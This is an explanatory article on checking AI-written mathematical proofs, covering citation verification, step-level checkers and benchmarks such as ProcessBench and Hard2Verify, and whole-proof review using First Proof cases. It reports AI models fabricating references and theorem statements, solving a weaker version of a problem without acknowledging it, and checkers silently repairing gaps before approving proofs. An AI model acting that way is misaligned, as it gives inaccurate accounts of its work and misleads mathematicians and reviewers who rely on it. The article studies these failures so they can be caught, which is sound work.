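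Newer models invent fewer references, but access to a database doesn't prevent all errors. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) cites tests in which error rates fell from over 70% with GPT-3 to under 50% with GPT-4, and notes that a model can still corrupt a reference while processing search results. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to mathematical research with AI, therefore tells the model never to write a citation from memory, but to find the source and confirm the exact title, all the authors, the year and the venue.

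In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers show clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as references to nonexistent papers. The Next Web describes it as the first formal penalty of this kind by a major preprint platform. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv uses a detection algorithm and also takes complaints from readers. After the ban, it may require an author's next papers, typically three, to pass peer review elsewhere first. *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence", which a reference to an invented paper can provide fairly easily. Citing a real paper for something it doesn't contain is less clear evidence, since human authors make that mistake too.

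### Does the source contain the claim?

Many of the serious citation failures in First Proof's second round, in June 2026, involved real papers. For a problem in metric geometry, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the problem itself and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of a paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the paper contains no such statement and that all three referees noticed.

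Other errors took more expertise to catch. In a solution to a problem about random processes, ChatGPT cited a theorem as holding "everywhere" when it holds only "almost everywhere", so it can fail on a negligible set of points. The proof depended on exactly those points, and the referees thought a non-expert would struggle to find the error. In another problem, ProofCouncil, a harness built mainly on the same model, gave two sources for a key fact, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees suspect that the fact is true, so they could not reject it with a counterexample, and after a long discussion they agreed that proving it would take substantial work.

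A wrong citation can also be harmless. In a proof about Möbius bands, ChatGPT credited a smooth construction to Michael Sadowsky, whose version is less smooth. Halpern and Weaver published a smooth one in 1977, so correcting the reference repairs the proof. The referees asked only for minor revisions.

QED, an open-source system that An and colleagues described in June 2026, has a more thorough citation checker. It uses several language models in separate roles to write and check research-level proofs. For every theorem it cites, the model writing the proof must give the exact statement, the title and authors of the source, the location within it, and an explanation of why the theorem's conditions hold. A separate model then does the following for each citation:

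1. It opens the link to confirm that the source is there.
2. It compares the title and authors with those in the proof.
3. It looks for the statement at the location given.
4. It compares the quoted statement with the original word for word.
5. It checks that the proof applies the theorem correctly and meets all its conditions.

The invented "Harmon's ratio lemma" from the previous section would fail at the first step. The lemmas in Question 5 could pass the first two steps and fail at the third, and the change from "almost everywhere" to "everywhere" would fail at the fourth. QED checks the reasoning line by line only after the proof passes these and its other preliminary checks.

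An and colleagues found errors in "a high percentage" of the citations that Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5 produced in research-level proofs when there was no dedicated citation checker. The models fabricated some theorem statements, credited some results to the wrong authors, gave links that did not work, and cited sources that did not contain the claim. An and colleagues also removed parts of QED and reran it on two probability problems. Without the required citation format, the system sometimes misstated a theorem so badly that the proof could not use it. Without the separate checker, one attempt relied on a theorem found only in unpublished research notes for a key step. These are the failures the checker is meant to catch, but two problems are too few to measure how often they happen.

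With GPT-5.5 as the checker, QED accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and human experts then accepted all 17. Even if the 17 were independent, this result would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 16% among accepted proofs, at the 95% confidence level. They probably aren't independent, since QED completed only five of its 18 projects and several of the accepted proofs may concern the same problem. The experts also judged the output of the whole system, so their verdicts don't measure how much the citation check contributed.

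### Do the theorem's conditions hold?

Critics object that lookup can show that a theorem exists and that the proof quotes it correctly, but not that the theorem applies. If a theorem requires a and b to be positive, for example, a catalogue can't show whether they are positive in a particular proof. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee add that lookup can't check claims a proof makes without a citation.

Supporters reply that having a theorem's exact statement makes the remaining work easier. In an earlier example, a proof applied the inequality of means to numbers that may be negative. A checker working from memory may forget that the theorem excludes negative numbers. A checker that has looked up the statement can read the condition and look for where the proof establishes it. QED also requires the proof to list the conditions of each cited theorem as separate goals.

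*Re²Math* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence on how much the two tasks differ. The study used 200 points in published proofs where the author relied on a theorem from another work. Seven models each saw the setting of the proof and the passage just before the citation. Each could make one Google Scholar search and open one source, then had to return a theorem that would justify the next step. Any suitable theorem counted, even if the author had used a different one. Another model judged whether the source supported the returned statement and whether the statement was enough to justify the step.

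| Model | Statement supported by its source | Also sufficient for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48 of 200 | 14 of 200 |
| Grok 4 | 83 of 200 | 7 of 200 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50 of 200 | 6 of 200 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 58 of 200 | 5 of 200 |

For Grok 4, 76 of the 83 supported statements did not justify the step. A checker that confirmed only the source and the wording would have accepted all 76. The exact counts depend on the judge. A human audit rejected three of 42 successes that used a different source from the author's, but corrections of that size hardly change the gap.

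The search engine was only part of the difficulty. Lyu and colleagues could obtain the source that the author had cited in roughly one-third of cases. When they gave the models that source, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 9 of 71 cases and Grok 4 in 2 of 74, which suggests that having the right paper is not enough. But the models still had to find the relevant theorem in the paper and work out what the proof needed. Checking a citation is easier, because the proof already names the theorem and shows how it is used. Re²Math does not measure how well models check citations.

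## The case for checking one step at a time

Even after a program has recomputed the arithmetic and a search has confirmed the citations, someone still has to judge whether each line of a proof follows from what came before. Supporters of step-level checking would judge each line separately. A single step is short, so the checker can give it full attention, and if it fails, the author learns which line to repair. A step that lacks an argument also can't pass just because the text around it sounds confident and the calculations there are correct.

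*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well checkers find the first error in a solution. One of its problems asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts a full turn to get cos 208°, but then uses the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to replace this with cos(−28°). The false rule is easy to miss among several true facts about the cosine, but easy to test when checked alone. At θ = 30°, its left side is about 0.87 and its right side about −0.87. The correct rule is cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which gives n = 152.

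Language models may also benefit from checking steps separately. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* reports that models often make faulty inferences when writing proofs but reject the same inferences when shown them alone. Those proofs use a small formal language, in which an inference can be taken out of its proof without losing any information. Steps in ordinary mathematical prose are harder to separate this way. Judging a step is also a different task from writing one, so the finding doesn't prove that isolating the step is what helps.

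### How models score steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution using only the problem and the steps up to that point. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, use a common design in which they insert a marker after each step, and a small network attached to a language model converts the model's internal state at each marker into a score. The user then sets a threshold, such as 0.5, and treats the first step that scores below it as the first error.

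The scores depend on the labels used in training. The 800,000 human labels from 2023, known as PRM800K, mark each step as good, neutral or bad. Math-Shepherd, a cheaper method, needs no human labellers. It cuts a solution off after a given step and has a language model finish it several times. If six of eight attempts reach the correct final answer, the step scores 0.75.

This score measures whether a step is useful, not whether it is valid. A false step can still score well if the model recovers from it or reaches the right answer through a second error. Zheng and colleagues add that the score depends on which model finishes the solutions. A problem that asks only for a proof has no final answer to compare with.

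She, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R-PRM*, trained a process reward model to write an analysis of each step before giving a yes-or-no verdict on it. The analysis reviews the earlier steps, identifies where the step's data come from and checks its calculations. R-PRM scored 70.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for an ordinary process reward model that Zheng and colleagues had trained from the same base model and human labels. Some of the gain may come from averaging ten analyses of every step, but the written analyses are useful anyway because an author can read them.

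A critic model needs no special training. The user gives a general language model the numbered steps and asks for either the number of the first wrong step or a verdict on every step. The better choice depends on the model. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods for finding the first error. Asking for a verdict on every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7, but lowered that of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6. They suggest that labelling every step makes a model examine the proof more closely, which helps only if the model is good at judging steps.

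### What first-error labels leave out

ProcessBench labels only the earliest error in each solution, because the correctness of later steps becomes ambiguous. In the cosine example, the solution goes on to replace cos(−28°) with cos 28°. The identity is true, but the step comes after an error, so two careful labellers could disagree about whether the step is correct.

The drawback is that this method doesn't test a checker on anything after the first error. Suppose a proof has a harmless slip in step 2 and a fatal gap in step 9. A checker that flags the slip gets full credit even if it would have missed the gap, while one that ignores the slip and finds the gap gets none. Kong and colleagues' objection to counting first errors, described earlier, applies here too.

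Hard2Verify labels every step, but it counts a step as wrong if that step derives from an earlier mistake. Olympiad graders do much the same when a solution must be entirely correct. But a checker that tested only whether each step follows from the previous one would accept a valid deduction from a false line, and Hard2Verify would record that as a missed error. So neither set of labels measures exactly what the argument for short steps is about.

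### ProcessBench

The 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench come from twelve open models and cover four collections of problems, from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH). Three experts with doctoral-level training looked for the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, more experts joined, up to five in total, until three gave the same answer.

Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Among the solutions with right answers, experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of those for school arithmetic problems and 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH problems.

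The main score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: how often the checker finds the first error in a flawed solution, and how often it passes a sound one. For accuracies a and b, this is 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either accuracy is low. On Omni-MATH, for example, Qwen2.5-Math-72B passed 96.3% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 19.0% of the flawed ones, according to the breakdown reprinted by She and colleagues. The harmonic mean of these is 31.7, while the ordinary average would be 57.7.

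ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution to a math problem. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest average F1 score, 87.9, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o. Process reward models, which are trained to score each step, did worse. The one that Zheng and colleagues trained on human labels scored 56.5. A Math-Shepherd model averaged 31.5, scoring 47.9 on school arithmetic and 23.8 on the competition problems in Omni-MATH.

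Process reward models soon improved, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B reached 78.3 in 2025. Progress since then looks slow. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) introduces a new training method, but a model from the Qwen2.5-Math-PRM family still has the best overall score in the paper's comparison.

ProcessBench probably understates the difficulty of the errors that matter most here. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because the experts could not agree on them, and a checker is likely to miss an error that five experts disagree about. They acknowledge that discarding these solutions may have removed especially hard cases.

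### Hard2Verify

In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues built a harder test from 80 problems in recent olympiads. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions with 1,860 steps, which human experts spent more than 500 hours labelling. A step passes only if it is correct and sufficiently justified, so "this follows from the lemma" fails if the lemma doesn't apply. The experts marked 780 steps, or 42%, as incorrect. More than half of Claude's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

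The table gives balanced accuracy, in percent, for some of the 29 checkers. For whole solutions, a checker accepts a solution only if it accepts every step.

| Checker | Judging each step | Judging the whole solution | Naming the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 89.7 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 85.7 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1 | 83.9 | 64.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 | 78.2 | 53.5 |
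| GPT-4.1 | 56.2 | 58.9 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8 | 66.8 | 41.8 |

GPT-5 is much better at rejecting flawed solutions than at naming the step where they first go wrong. A checker can correctly reject a solution while objecting to the wrong line. So even the best checker in this test only partly fulfills the promise that step-level checking will locate errors.

The weaker checkers pass nearly every step, so they catch almost none of the errors. On the task of finding the first error, Llama-3.3-70B's harmonic mean score fell from 58.0 on ProcessBench to 2.5 on Hard2Verify, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's fell from 78.3 to 37.3.

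Seed-OSS-36B accepted two steps that each lacked part of the argument, and these errors are typical of what Pandit and colleagues saw. In one solution, Gemini needed an identity between polynomials but had proved equality at only one point. In another, Claude split a problem into cases and left one out.

Pandit and colleagues also find that the three models label their own steps correctly more often than they write correct steps, and take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that gets 60% of its steps right can label 60% of them correctly by approving them all, and any real skill at checking would raise that share. More reasoning did improve checking, raising gpt-oss-120B's harmonic mean for single steps from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest.

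Requiring every step to pass can also lead a checker to reject sound proofs. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, it accepts a sound nine-step proof 83% of the time (0.98⁹) but a sound 100-step proof only 13% of the time. In practice the mistakes won't be independent, but a longer proof still gives a strict checker more chances to reject a sound step, which may be one reason models prompted to check step by step sometimes reject sound proofs.

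Newer results control for this by limiting the share of sound solutions a checker may reject. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (October 2026) used gpt-oss-120B on Hard2Verify. With a limit of 5%, a single judging prompt rejected 54.4% of the flawed solutions, and a more elaborate method, OSVerify, rejected 84.7%. On FirstProof-Eval, OSVerify rejected 58.0% at the same limit. These figures are for verdicts on whole solutions, so they don't measure how well the checkers located the errors.

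The tendency to approve steps can be partly adjusted. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) changed the internal activity of small models to control how strictly they judged proofs. This improved their scores on both ProcessBench and Hard2Verify more than rewording the prompt did.

### PRMBench and the classes of error

Neither of these tests reports results by class of error. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) does, using planted errors. GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions from PRM800K so that each contained a particular kind of flaw. Volunteers inspected a tenth of the results and judged more than 92% of the changes to be correct examples. The collection has 6,216 problems in nine classes, one of which contains only correct solutions.

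Some of the classes resemble those used here. A missing prerequisite, meaning an absent condition or assumption, is close to a hidden premise. A domain error uses a rule that is valid elsewhere but not in this problem, much like a misapplied theorem. Circular logic is harder to match. Song and colleagues define it as reasoning that loops back to an earlier step and classify it as redundancy, but a proof can assume its conclusion without repeating any line.

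The score combines two F1 scores (each the harmonic mean of precision and recall), one for recognising correct steps and one for recognising wrong ones. The table shows the human score, the best score in each class among the 25 models, and the effect of the extra training Pisano and Navigli gave Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in April 2026.

| Planted flaw | Humans | Best of 25 models | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | After training on planning data |
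|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | 81.6 | 63.3 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Circular logic | 81.7 | 63.8 | 55.1 | 60.1 |
| Redundant step | 80.2 | 68.5 | 49.0 | 50.6 |
| Subtly altered statement | 82.1 | 71.2 | 69.1 | 70.5 |
| Contradiction between steps | 85.0 | 72.3 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Domain error | 81.3 | 73.8 | 66.3 | 67.8 |
| Contradiction of known facts | 84.8 | 74.5 | 71.8 | 73.7 |
| Confident false statement | 86.1 | 78.6 | 78.5 | 78.6 |

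Humans did about equally well in every class, while the models were weakest on missing prerequisites and circular logic. One would expect this pattern from a checker that reads the steps as written, because a missing condition, unlike a false statement, isn't on the page to test. The exact ranking is less certain, because Song and colleagues tested o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which have some of the best scores, on only 394 problems. All 25 models are also old by now, and the errors that GPT-4o planted in correct solutions may differ from those that models make themselves.

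Many of the models were again biased towards approving steps. ReasonEval-7B, a process reward model, passed 95.5% of the correct steps and caught 21.2% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o was more balanced, at 82.9% and 58.2%.

Pisano and Navigli made their extra training data from planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or ferrying cars across a river. A program can work out exactly whether a move is allowed and whether it leads towards the goal, so they got about a million labelled steps without human labellers. They hoped that a model trained to check whether a move's conditions hold would also check conditions in ordinary reasoning.

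The class results give this idea mixed support. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the largest gains were in circular logic (5.0 points) and missing prerequisites (2.6). But when Pisano and Navigli added the same data to a model trained on Math-Shepherd labels, its score on missing prerequisites rose by 5.1 points, less than in most other classes, and its score on contradictions of known facts rose by 9.2. The stronger Qwen model's score on ProcessBench hardly changed, rising from 73.5 to 73.6.

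In the class with only correct solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's score dropped from 99.7 to 49.9 after the training, but this drop is probably an artefact. Pisano and Navigli describe the score as the plain average of the two F1 scores. This class has no wrong steps to find, so the F1 for wrong steps is zero and even a perfect checker can't score above 50. The four other models that they trained and scored on PRMBench also scored between 42 and 50 in this class. The earlier 99.7 therefore seems to come from a different way of scoring.

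### Sun's test on research proofs

ProcessBench, Hard2Verify and PRMBench use school or competition problems. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, June 2026) instead compares ways of checking 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof's first round. Eleven of the proofs were sound, nine by Google DeepMind's Aletheia and two by OpenAI. Ten were flawed. Eight of these had errors that the First Proof mathematicians had described, and the other two were by Aletheia and OpenAI, one each.

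Sun tested four methods, all with GPT-5.4 at a very high reasoning setting. The simplest prompted the model to judge the whole proof. Another ran the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and told it to be strict and read sentence by sentence before giving one verdict. A third split the proof into small steps, and Codex wrote a separate assessment of each. The fourth was an agent that also had to record the source of every claim a step relied on. To succeed on a flawed proof, a method had to reject it and point to a step that was wrong. The table gives averages over three runs.

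| Method | Flawed proofs caught (of 10) | Sound proofs accepted (of 11) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, GPT-5.4 | 7.67 | 8.33 | 16 |
| Whole proof, Codex | 8 | 7.33 | 15.33 |
| Sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Agent recording sources | 10 | 8 | 18 |

The agent marks every step as open, verified or flawed, with all steps starting as open. It rewrites each step in more detail and lists what the step uses under three headings: statements from the proof itself, outside results, and routine background such as algebra. It marks a step as verified only if each outside result has a proof or a precise source and the agent has explained why the result applies. To mark a step as flawed, the agent must show the error, such as a false statement or an invalid inference, and then recheck its objection. It rejects the proof if it confirms an error or makes no progress in five attempts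 in a row.

Aletheia's proof of Question 7 was the only flawed proof that all three simpler methods accepted. The proof concerns a space X that covers another space Y twice over. It asserts as a general rule that a version of the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a space's shape, is then twice as large for X as for Y. The rule fails for the infinite spaces in the proof. Substituting "two" into the rule is trivial, so the step looks correct to a checker that takes the rule for granted. Listing the rule as an outside result makes the agent look for a source, and it can't find one.

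All three of the agent's false alarms involved conditions that experts take for granted. In one, also for Question 7, the agent refused to assume that a certain group was "linear", meaning that matrices can represent it, although specialists in that area assume this by convention. When Sun supplied the linearity condition and a sketch of the reference solution, the agent verified the proof. In two proofs for Question 10, the agent objected that some diagonal entries of a matrix might be zero, so the proof could not divide by them. The stated conditions allow zeros, but experts assume that they don't occur in such problems. All three proofs rely on unstated premises, and whether it is a mistake to reject them depends on the reader.

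The sample is too small to rank the step-level methods. The agent caught one more flawed proof than sentence-by-sentence reading, but it also rejected one more sound proof. It caught all ten flawed proofs, which is compatible with missing up to about 26% of flawed proofs of this kind at the 95% confidence level. The difference is clearer between the two Codex methods that read sentence by sentence. Separate assessments produced 18 correct results and a single verdict produced 15.33, which is still a gap of fewer than three proofs.

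When Sun simply asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to find "any flaws or nontrivial gaps", it did even better, solving all 21 cases. Sun suspects that Gemini had seen First Proof material in training, since the problems and expert comments were online. That may be right, but GPT-5.4 could have seen it too. Sun discarded runs whose logs mentioned First Proof, which removes visible lookups but not what a model has memorised. Asking for flaws may also be a better prompt than asking whether a proof is correct.

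Sun cut the flawed proof for Question 7 down to its main argument, added the linearity condition, and reran the agent on it ten times. The agent rejected the proof nine times. It accepted the proof once, after approving the false step at the start without careful checking. When the agent correctly called the step flawed, it argued that the step contradicted other statements in the proof. That was a bad reason, because the argument was a proof by contradiction, which is supposed to produce a contradiction.

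### Steps that are valid only in context

That mistake points to the main objection to step-level checking, which is that a step can be valid alone and wrong in context, or the reverse. In the earlier example, dividing by ab was valid only if a and b were known to have the same sign. An assumption made for one case of an argument no longer holds in the next, even if the sentence that uses it looks the same.

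Supporters reply that a checker can have the context it needs without reading the step as part of a persuasive whole. Process reward models already take the problem and the earlier steps as input. Sun's agent also selects the statements that a step depends on, including unstated conditions, and should use only those still in force at that step. In the division example, "ab is positive" would be one of these statements, and the agent would have to find where the problem or the proof establishes it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) compares several ways of dividing a proof, including one that grades each step in isolation, and block verification keeps related steps together.

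The reply works well for hidden premises and misapplied theorems, because in both cases a specific step depends on something the checker can ask for. It works less well when the proof changes the problem or never shows that its parts fit together. A supporter can treat "these cases cover everything" as one more step, and the experts behind Hard2Verify did mark Claude's incomplete case split as an error. But either the proof has to include that step or the checker has to notice that it is missing, and to notice that, the checker has to compare the finished argument with the original claim.

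## The case for judging the whole proof

Supporters of whole-answer review argue that a proof can fail even when each of its steps is valid. It may prove the wrong statement, or several true statements that don't together imply the original claim. These errors appear only when a checker compares the whole argument with that claim, so someone who judges one line at a time may miss them.

The first round of First Proof provides examples of these failures. The mathematician behind each question commented on the best answers that Abouzaid and colleagues obtained from Gemini and ChatGPT. In their report on the second round, Abouzaid and colleagues call the first an informal experiment and note that they did not grade its solutions, so the comments don't show how common these failures are.

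### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Question 3, from Lauren Williams, asks for a Markov chain, a process that jumps at random among a set of states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The chain must have a stationary distribution (the share of time it spends in each state in the long run) that Williams defined with a family of "interpolation polynomials". The chain must also be nontrivial, so the solver cannot use those polynomials to describe the jump probabilities.

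The best answers used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to build a chain with any desired distribution. Suppose the chain should spend twice as much time in state A as in state B. The algorithm accepts every proposed jump from B to A but only half of those from A to B. If the chain spends 2/3 of its time in A and 1/3 in B, the jumps in the two directions balance, because 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 × 1. The same reasoning works for any number of states, so the steps of such a proof can all be correct. But the algorithm uses the desired distribution to set the jump probabilities, which the question forbids. In some answers the model had replaced the polynomials with an equivalent formula, so even searching for the polynomials would not have revealed the problem.

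Other answers dropped the word "interpolation" and dealt with the ordinary versions of the polynomials, for which Ayyer, Martin and Williams had already published a chain. These aren't the polynomials in the question, but an answer like this can also pass a citation check, because the paper exists and contains the cited theorem, which applies to the polynomials in the answer.

The change can be much smaller. Question 2, from Paul Nelson, asks whether a single function W works for every member π of a large family. In some attempts, the model constructed a W that depended on π. Nelson calls the requirement of a single W critical, because without it the problem is much easier and has a well-known solution. Only some of these attempts included an acknowledgment that the problem solved was weaker. First Proof later scored acknowledged partial results differently from incorrect solutions. According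 to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), incorrect solutions in the October 2026 round could score below zero, while an acknowledged partial result scored zero for correctness.

To check that a proof establishes the statement it was asked to prove, a checker needs the full question and the full result. Supporters of step-level checking could treat this missing comparison as one more step, but making it is already a limited form of whole-answer review.

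### Correct pieces that do not fit together

Question 8, from Mohammed Abouzaid, concerns a surface in four-dimensional space made of flat faces, with four meeting at every corner. The faces satisfy a geometric condition called "Lagrangian". The question is whether one can always smooth the surface without breaking that condition. The two best answers correctly showed how to smooth the surface near any one corner, using essentially the same linear algebra as the human solution. Their next step was an attempt to join these local smoothings into a smoothing of the whole surface.

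Abouzaid knew there had to be a gap before he found it. Both proofs change coordinates near each corner and near each edge to bring the surface into a standard position, but neither addresses whether these choices are compatible. Every edge ends at a corner, so the choices can conflict there.

After a careful reading, Abouzaid traced the gap in one answer to the claim that the neighbourhoods of the edges and corners can be disjoint. In the other answer, smoothing the corners changes the shape of the surface near the edges, so the method for smoothing edges no longer applies.

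This example supports whole-answer review less clearly than Question 3 does, because each fault turned out to lie in a particular step. A good step-level checker might have rejected the claim about disjoint neighbourhoods without considering the rest of the proof. The second fault is harder to find by checking single steps, because it arises when one valid move affects the conditions for another. In both cases, Abouzaid could tell from the whole answer that something was missing and that it was worth reading on.

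The errors also fall between fatal and recoverable, because they can be repaired, but only with significant calculation. Abouzaid expects this calculation to become "extremely burdensome" in any generalisation.

### Rejecting an argument from its outline

An experienced reader can sometimes reject a proof without finding the faulty line. One method is to check where the proof uses each condition in the problem. In the earlier example, a/b + b/a ≥ 2 holds when a and b have the same sign but fails for a = 1 and b = −1. An argument that never uses the signs would apply to that case too, so it must contain an error or a gap.

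Nikhil Srivastava applies this test in comments on Question 4. The question asks whether a certain inequality holds between the Φ values of two polynomials with only real roots, p and q, and a third polynomial, r, that combines them. ChatGPT's false claim about residues was one error in its attempt, but Srivastava also explains why the strategy could not succeed even with the residues corrected. The inequality is false for arbitrary polynomials, and the attempt never uses the fact that r inherits real roots from p and q. It also analyses a function derived from r but never mentions the corresponding functions for p and q, although the inequality compares all three polynomials.

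Shmuel Weinberger used a known example to conclude that a whole group of AI proofs answering Question 7 must fail. The proofs relied on only two properties of the space involved. A construction by Fowler has rational versions of both, yet it has the kind of symmetry that the proofs were supposed to rule out.

Nelson considered the proof's overall strategy before looking for the specific error. In its best attempt at Question 2, ChatGPT tried to make a certain expression constant so that its integral could not be zero. Nelson saw that this was impossible even in the simplest case, then looked for the first place where the proof claimed more than is generally true, and found a "standard" existence result that never holds.

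Supporters of step-level checking can reply that an invalid argument must contain a faulty step if every step is on the page and the last line is the statement asked for. But proofs in ordinary prose leave steps out, and a checker who knows that the method can't work also knows to look for what is missing.

These outline tests are limited by the expertise they require. Weinberger knew Fowler's construction, and a checker who didn't would have had no reason to doubt the method. Language models don't reliably supply the missing expertise. In Sun's comparison, GPT-5.4 accepted a flawed answer to Question 7 when it judged the proof as a whole.

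### Six models and three prompts

In April 2026, Naik and colleagues measured how well language models judge whole proofs. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B and 122B. The proofs were language models' attempts at olympiad-level problems, from three collections that human experts had graded. The checkers saw only the problem and the proof, with no reference solution or marking scheme. Where the experts had given marks out of 7, only a 7 counted as correct, so a checker that accepted a proof marked 6 had missed an error.

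Balanced accuracy, averaged over the prompts, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models fell behind mainly by accepting flawed proofs. On average, their rate of missed errors was 13.3 percentage points higher than the two frontier models' rate, while the average difference in false alarms was only 1.1 points.

The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. A strict prompt that told the model to check each proof step by step cut balanced accuracy by up to 27.3%, with the largest drop for GPT-5.2. Under this prompt, most models missed almost no errors but rejected many sound proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a model working step by step may miss the larger structure that resolves an apparent local problem. Proofs by contradiction are an obvious example.

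That explanation is a conjecture. The prompt was strict as well as stepwise, so its strictness alone might account for the drop. All three prompts also asked for a single verdict on the whole proof, so the result is a warning about one way of instructing a whole-proof reader. It doesn't show that assessing each step separately would do worse.

The same strict prompt helped a weaker model. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, tried it on Qwen3-30B, taking the majority verdict of five runs. With a general prompt, the model accepted nearly every sound proof, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were sound. With the strict prompt, 58% were sound, and the model still accepted 87% of the sound proofs. Strictness can greatly improve a checker that approves almost everything, but GPT-5.2 was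 already rejecting most flawed proofs, so strictness was less likely to help it and more likely to hurt.

On problems with numerical answers, however, the strict prompt made Qwen3-30B accept only 15.5% of the solutions that had the right answer, down from 75% with the general prompt. Some of the rejected solutions may have had flawed reasoning despite their right answers, but the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 58% to 65%. Mahdavi and colleagues also found no improvement from splitting proofs into steps and judging each step independently.

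### Two ways to miss an error

Naik and colleagues read through cases where checkers had accepted flawed proofs and found two common patterns. In the first, the checker repeats the flawed reasoning and approves it. For example, one proof combined inequalities in an invalid way, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the step without checking it.

In the second pattern, the checker repairs the proof without reporting that it needed repair. When another proof had an incomplete case analysis, GPT-OSS-120B invented the missing justification and accepted the proof. Both patterns were widespread in all the models. Silent repair is probably especially dangerous with hidden premises and logical leaps, because a capable reader fills in such gaps out of habit.

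Naik and colleagues wanted to find out whether small models could recognise these errors at all, but the expert grades didn't specify what was wrong with each proof. They had GPT-5 Mini describe the errors in 140 flawed proofs, using correct solutions and marking schemes, and inspected 15 of the descriptions themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then wrote and refined prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, aiming for at least one prompt to find the described error in every flawed proof.

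The search produced twelve prompts, which between them caught all but 3 of the 140 errors. (The paper's introduction says all but 5.) Some of them still go through the proof one step at a time, while others ask a question about the whole:

- Logic Chain Verifier identifies the premises of each step and checks that the conclusion follows. It caught the invalid combination of inequalities.
- Proof Repair tells the model to look for changes that would make the proof correct, and to reject the proof if it needs any. This turns silent repair into a way of detecting errors, and it caught the incomplete case analysis.
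- False Lemma Verifier tries to disprove each lemma with a simple counterexample.
- Extreme Skeptic starts from the assumption that the proof is wrong. Its checklist includes whether the proof addresses the right problem.

No single prompt came close to the combined result. The strictest prompt, Extreme Skeptic, correctly identified 108 of the errors. Two of the prompts produced different verdicts on 51% of the problems.

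The total of 137 is probably too optimistic as a forecast for new proofs, because Claude Code kept adjusting the prompts to these same 140 errors. Its instructions were to write general prompts, but some look tailored. False Lemma Verifier, for example, includes a warning about lemmas that split a tree by removing an edge. With the same prompts, GPT-OSS-20B also flagged 137 of the 140 proofs and Qwen3.5-35B flagged 90, but only about 85% of their objections matched the described errors, so they rejected roughly 117 and 76 proofs for the right reason.

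### From twelve prompts to one verdict

The twelve prompts also raised many false alarms, and the worst rejected up to 37.3% of sound proofs. Requiring a proof to satisfy all twelve would reject even more sound proofs, just as requiring every step to pass does, because each additional check is another chance for a false alarm.

Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search, this time for the set of prompts and the voting rule with the best balanced accuracy. The ensemble they found calls the model twelve times. Five calls use the same general grading prompt, and the other seven each use a different specialised prompt. The ensemble accepts a proof if at least eight of the twelve calls accept it.

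One of the specialised prompts, Entailment Analysis, targets the failures in Questions 2 and 3. The model must first state precisely what the problem requires, then what the proof establishes, and then list any gaps between them. The gaps to look for include missing cases, a proof of the converse, and a proof that claims to be general but works only for special cases.

On one of the three collections, the ensemble raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, above both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On another, GPT-OSS-120B with the ensemble still missed 14% of the flawed proofs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2, but it had the lowest false-alarm rate, also 14%. The second comparison may slightly overstate the ensemble's performance, because the proofs used to tune it came from the same collection.

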